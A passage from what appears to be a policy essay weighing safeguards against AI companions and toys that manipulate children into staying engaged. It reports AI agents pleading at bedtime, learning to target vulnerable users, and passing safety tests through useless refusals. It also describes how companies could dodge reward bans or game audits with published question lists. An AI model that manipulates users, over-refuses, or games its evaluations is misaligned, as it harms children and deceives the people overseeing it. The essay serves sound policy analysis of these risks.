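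The most direct approach is to stop rewarding the model for engagement, such as extra minutes or return visits, when the user is a minor. The company would instead score replies to children on whether they are accurate, kind and suitable for the child's age. A plea to stay would score no higher than a plain goodnight. This would also remove the reward for tactics that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of banned phrases can't do. The model might still plead because of its character's description or because it imitates clingy people.

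A company could follow the rule and still get much the same result by using a substitute for engagement. Meta's main reward for its AI characters came from a model that predicted which replies paid annotators would find engaging, and a ban on rewarding minutes would not cover that reward. A company could also train ten versions without any engagement reward and release the one that children used longest. The rule would therefore have to cover every use of engagement figures to decide what children hear, including which version the company releases and which characters its app promotes. The company could still measure use for other purposes, such as noticing when a child talks until two in the morning.

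A rule against rewarding engagement would discard some useful information, since children abandon toys that bore or misunderstand them. The robot tutors in preschools used this information well. An exception for lessons that measurably teach something would preserve that use, though companies would soon market many companions as tutors.

In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) argues for comprehensive privacy law and large penalties to change companies' business models. This addresses a weakness in any rule about what an AI is rewarded for, because a company that earns more when children stay longer will keep looking for substitutes for a banned reward.

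A second approach is to exclude children's sessions from the training data, so that the agent can't learn which lines work on them. This would require a very accurate age check. If a quarter of a service's users are children and the check misses one child in twelve, children would still supply 2.7 percent of the remaining sessions. In Marcus Williams and colleagues' simulation, an agent learned to single out vulnerable users when they made up just 2 percent of the total. Not every child would respond to pleading, but these figures leave little room for error in the age check.

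Excluding children's data from training prevents the agent from specializing in children, but it doesn't make the agent safe for them. In the invented farewell example, an agent trained only on adults would still learn the teaser and use it on everyone, and the teaser kept children longer than it kept adults.

A toy that never learns from children may keep mishearing them, as Gabbo misheard a three-year-old who said he was sad. The rule could let companies use recordings to improve speech recognition, with a parent's consent, but not in any part of the system that chooses replies. American companies already have to handle some children's records separately. As Beales explains, federal rules require websites and online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed at them or its operator knows their age.

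Outsiders can't confirm either safeguard by talking to the toy. Someone has to inspect the company's training records.

### Neutral farewells and limits on memory

A rule on farewells would require a short, friendly goodbye whenever a user says they are leaving, with no question, new topic or mention of the companion's feelings. It would stop the bedtime plea whatever had caused it, and it would stop the secret about dragons too. It is clearly feasible, since Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. (With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.)

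But a rule about goodbyes would not cover most chatbot conversations, which end without one. The software would also have to recognize indirect goodbyes, such as a child saying "Mummy says teeth." Even then, the companion could plead five minutes before bedtime or send a notification the next morning. It could also use charm instead of pleading. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that told him to enjoy his day at school, then added that in the evening "I want to hear how it all went." A parent might say the same, and a rule strict enough to forbid it would make companions rather cold.

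Neutral farewells have few drawbacks, but when a teenager's goodbye suggests that he may be about to harm himself, the companion should not simply wish him goodnight.

Limits on memory address a different danger, that an agent will learn what works on one child. Suppose a toy says it is lonely on Monday and Tuesday, and the child stays both times. If the toy can't use a record of this, it has less basis for repeating the tactic on Wednesday. Memory can also create a bond without any deliberate tactic. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt her companion genuinely cared because it brought up small details from days earlier. Another found hers more endearing as it learned more about her.

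Some of the most valuable uses of companions also depend on memory. A reading tutor needs a record of which words a child found difficult last week, and any companion should remember a peanut allergy. A better limit might depend on how the company uses the information. A companion could remember facts that help with a task or keep the child safe, but not how she responded to attempts to keep her using it.

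That distinction is easy to abuse. A company might store "likes long bedtime chats" as a harmless preference when the child actually finds it hard to leave. A memory limit also can't stop an agent from reacting to cues in the current conversation, such as a young voice, or from using habits it learned from thousands of other children.

### Audits with simulated children

Auditors could use software to play the child, to avoid exposing real children to a product that may manipulate them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users aged 3 to 29 in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. (Kaicheng Shen is not the Shen who led the study of chatbot addiction.) They had six language models play companions, such as "Bobo" for the youngest children.

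Each simulated user had a personality, memories and numerical ratings for states such as separation anxiety. The ratings changed a little each day in response to the conversations. Each of the 432 trials lasted 30 simulated days, with up to seven exchanges a day. A separate part of the system scored the companion's safety from 0 to 4.

Emotional dependence was the second-weakest of six areas, averaging about 2.8. It includes a measure called "Separation Protocol" for children aged 3 to 6. Problems there tended to appear early, so an auditor may need less than a month to catch a toy that pleads with children.

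The paper's main claim is that short tests overstate safety and that a stable result takes about 20 days of conversation. Long tests may well be necessary, but the measure behind this claim doesn't establish it. By day 30, between 38 and 56 percent of trials, depending on the model, still had an average score at least as high as on the first day. But roughly half the trials would end below their first-day score even if a companion's scores only varied at random around a constant level. And a trial that began with a perfect 4 could only stay level or fall.

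An audit for manipulation needs a comparison. The auditor could create pairs of simulated six-year-olds who are identical except that one always stays when the toy asks and the other always leaves. If the first child in each pair comes to hear more pleas than the second as the weeks pass, the toy is adapting to her. Pairs that differ only in whether the user sounds like a child or an adult would show whether the toy treats children differently from the start.

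Rare behavior takes a lot of testing to detect. If a toy pleads at one goodnight in a hundred, an auditor needs to test about 300 goodnights to have a 95 percent chance of hearing it plead at least once.

The simulated children also have to be believable. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots respond to adolescents' mental health problems, clinicians checked whether simulated teenagers' messages sounded realistic, without knowing which program had written them. To score chatbot replies, *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) asked people who work with children aged 8 to 18 whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or largely unchanged. This can identify chatbots that pass safety tests by giving useless refusals.

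Auditors don't always need the company's cooperation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots through their public interfaces, using invented users in a suicidal crisis. Testing this way also makes it harder for a company to prepare a special version for the audit. A company might still recognize the auditor's accounts or train its model to pass a published list of questions, so auditors would need to vary their scripts and keep some secret.

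Audits do not directly take anything away from children, but they cost money and delay improvements, which would be hardest on small companies. Their main limitation is that the simulation's designers decide whether the simulated child stays. An audit can therefore show what a toy says to a child who finds it hard to leave, but not how many real children find it hard.

### Design codes

A design code sets general duties for a whole product instead of banning particular messages. The UK's Children's Code, in force since 2020, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys, and makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. It tells companies to give children a neutral choice about whether to continue, without suggesting that they will lose out if they stop. That wording fits the secret about dragons even better than it fits the lonely toy. The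 code also distinguishes five age groups, so its requirements can differ for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old.

But the code is part of data protection law, so it is strongest where a company uses a child's personal data to hold her attention. It may not cover a toy scripted to plead with every user. Broad duties also leave companies to make the first judgment about a child's best interests, and a company can document that judgment carefully and still get it wrong.

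UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, cannot make such rules, but its advice can reach countries that don't have them. In *Beyond algorithms*, written for UNICEF's research office, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) call for age limits, clear notices, limits on persuasive techniques aimed at young users, and ways for families to get redress. They also point out that a chatbot's invitations may be especially hard to resist for children from cultures where refusing an offer is inappropriate. An audit that simulated only American children would not detect this effect.

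Their most demanding principle is that companies should withhold a technology from children when its safety is in doubt. That seems reasonable for toys for three-year-olds, because there is little evidence yet that those toys do children any good. It is harder to apply to a lonely 15-year-old, who loses something if denied a companion that turns out to be harmless.

### Are parents and education enough?

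Some people would leave most of this to families. Parents know their own children and can judge whether a ten-year-old is enjoying a talking robot or becoming too attached to it. They can set a bedtime limit, read transcripts or take the toy away without a government deciding what a companion may say.

Education can change how children see these products. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which children's trust in an agent shifted most when they learned where its information came from. In van Straten and colleagues' experiment, an adult's explanations lowered children's trust in a robot within minutes, but the children felt no less close to it. The adult also sat beside the child throughout, which few parents can do. A four-year-old may not understand such explanations at all.

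Parental controls work best when the parent can see the problem. A parent can set the hour when the toy switches off, and that alone would defeat the bedtime plea. But a parent can't find out what the company rewards or compare what the toy tells different children. Reading every transcript would take hours and deprive a teenager of privacy he may reasonably expect.

Parents may also like the style that worries researchers. Among the parents in Kim and colleagues' study who would let their child use either chatbot, 53 percent preferred the warm one for their child and 29 percent the plainer one. They may be right about their own children, but their choices would do little to discourage companies from making companions that build attachment.

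Vosloo and Aptel agree that parents and teachers are responsible for setting boundaries, but say they need support to do it. Adults with impaired judgment may have nobody to set boundaries for them. The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot tended to have poorer relationships with their families, so relying on parents may give the least protection to the children most drawn to these companions.
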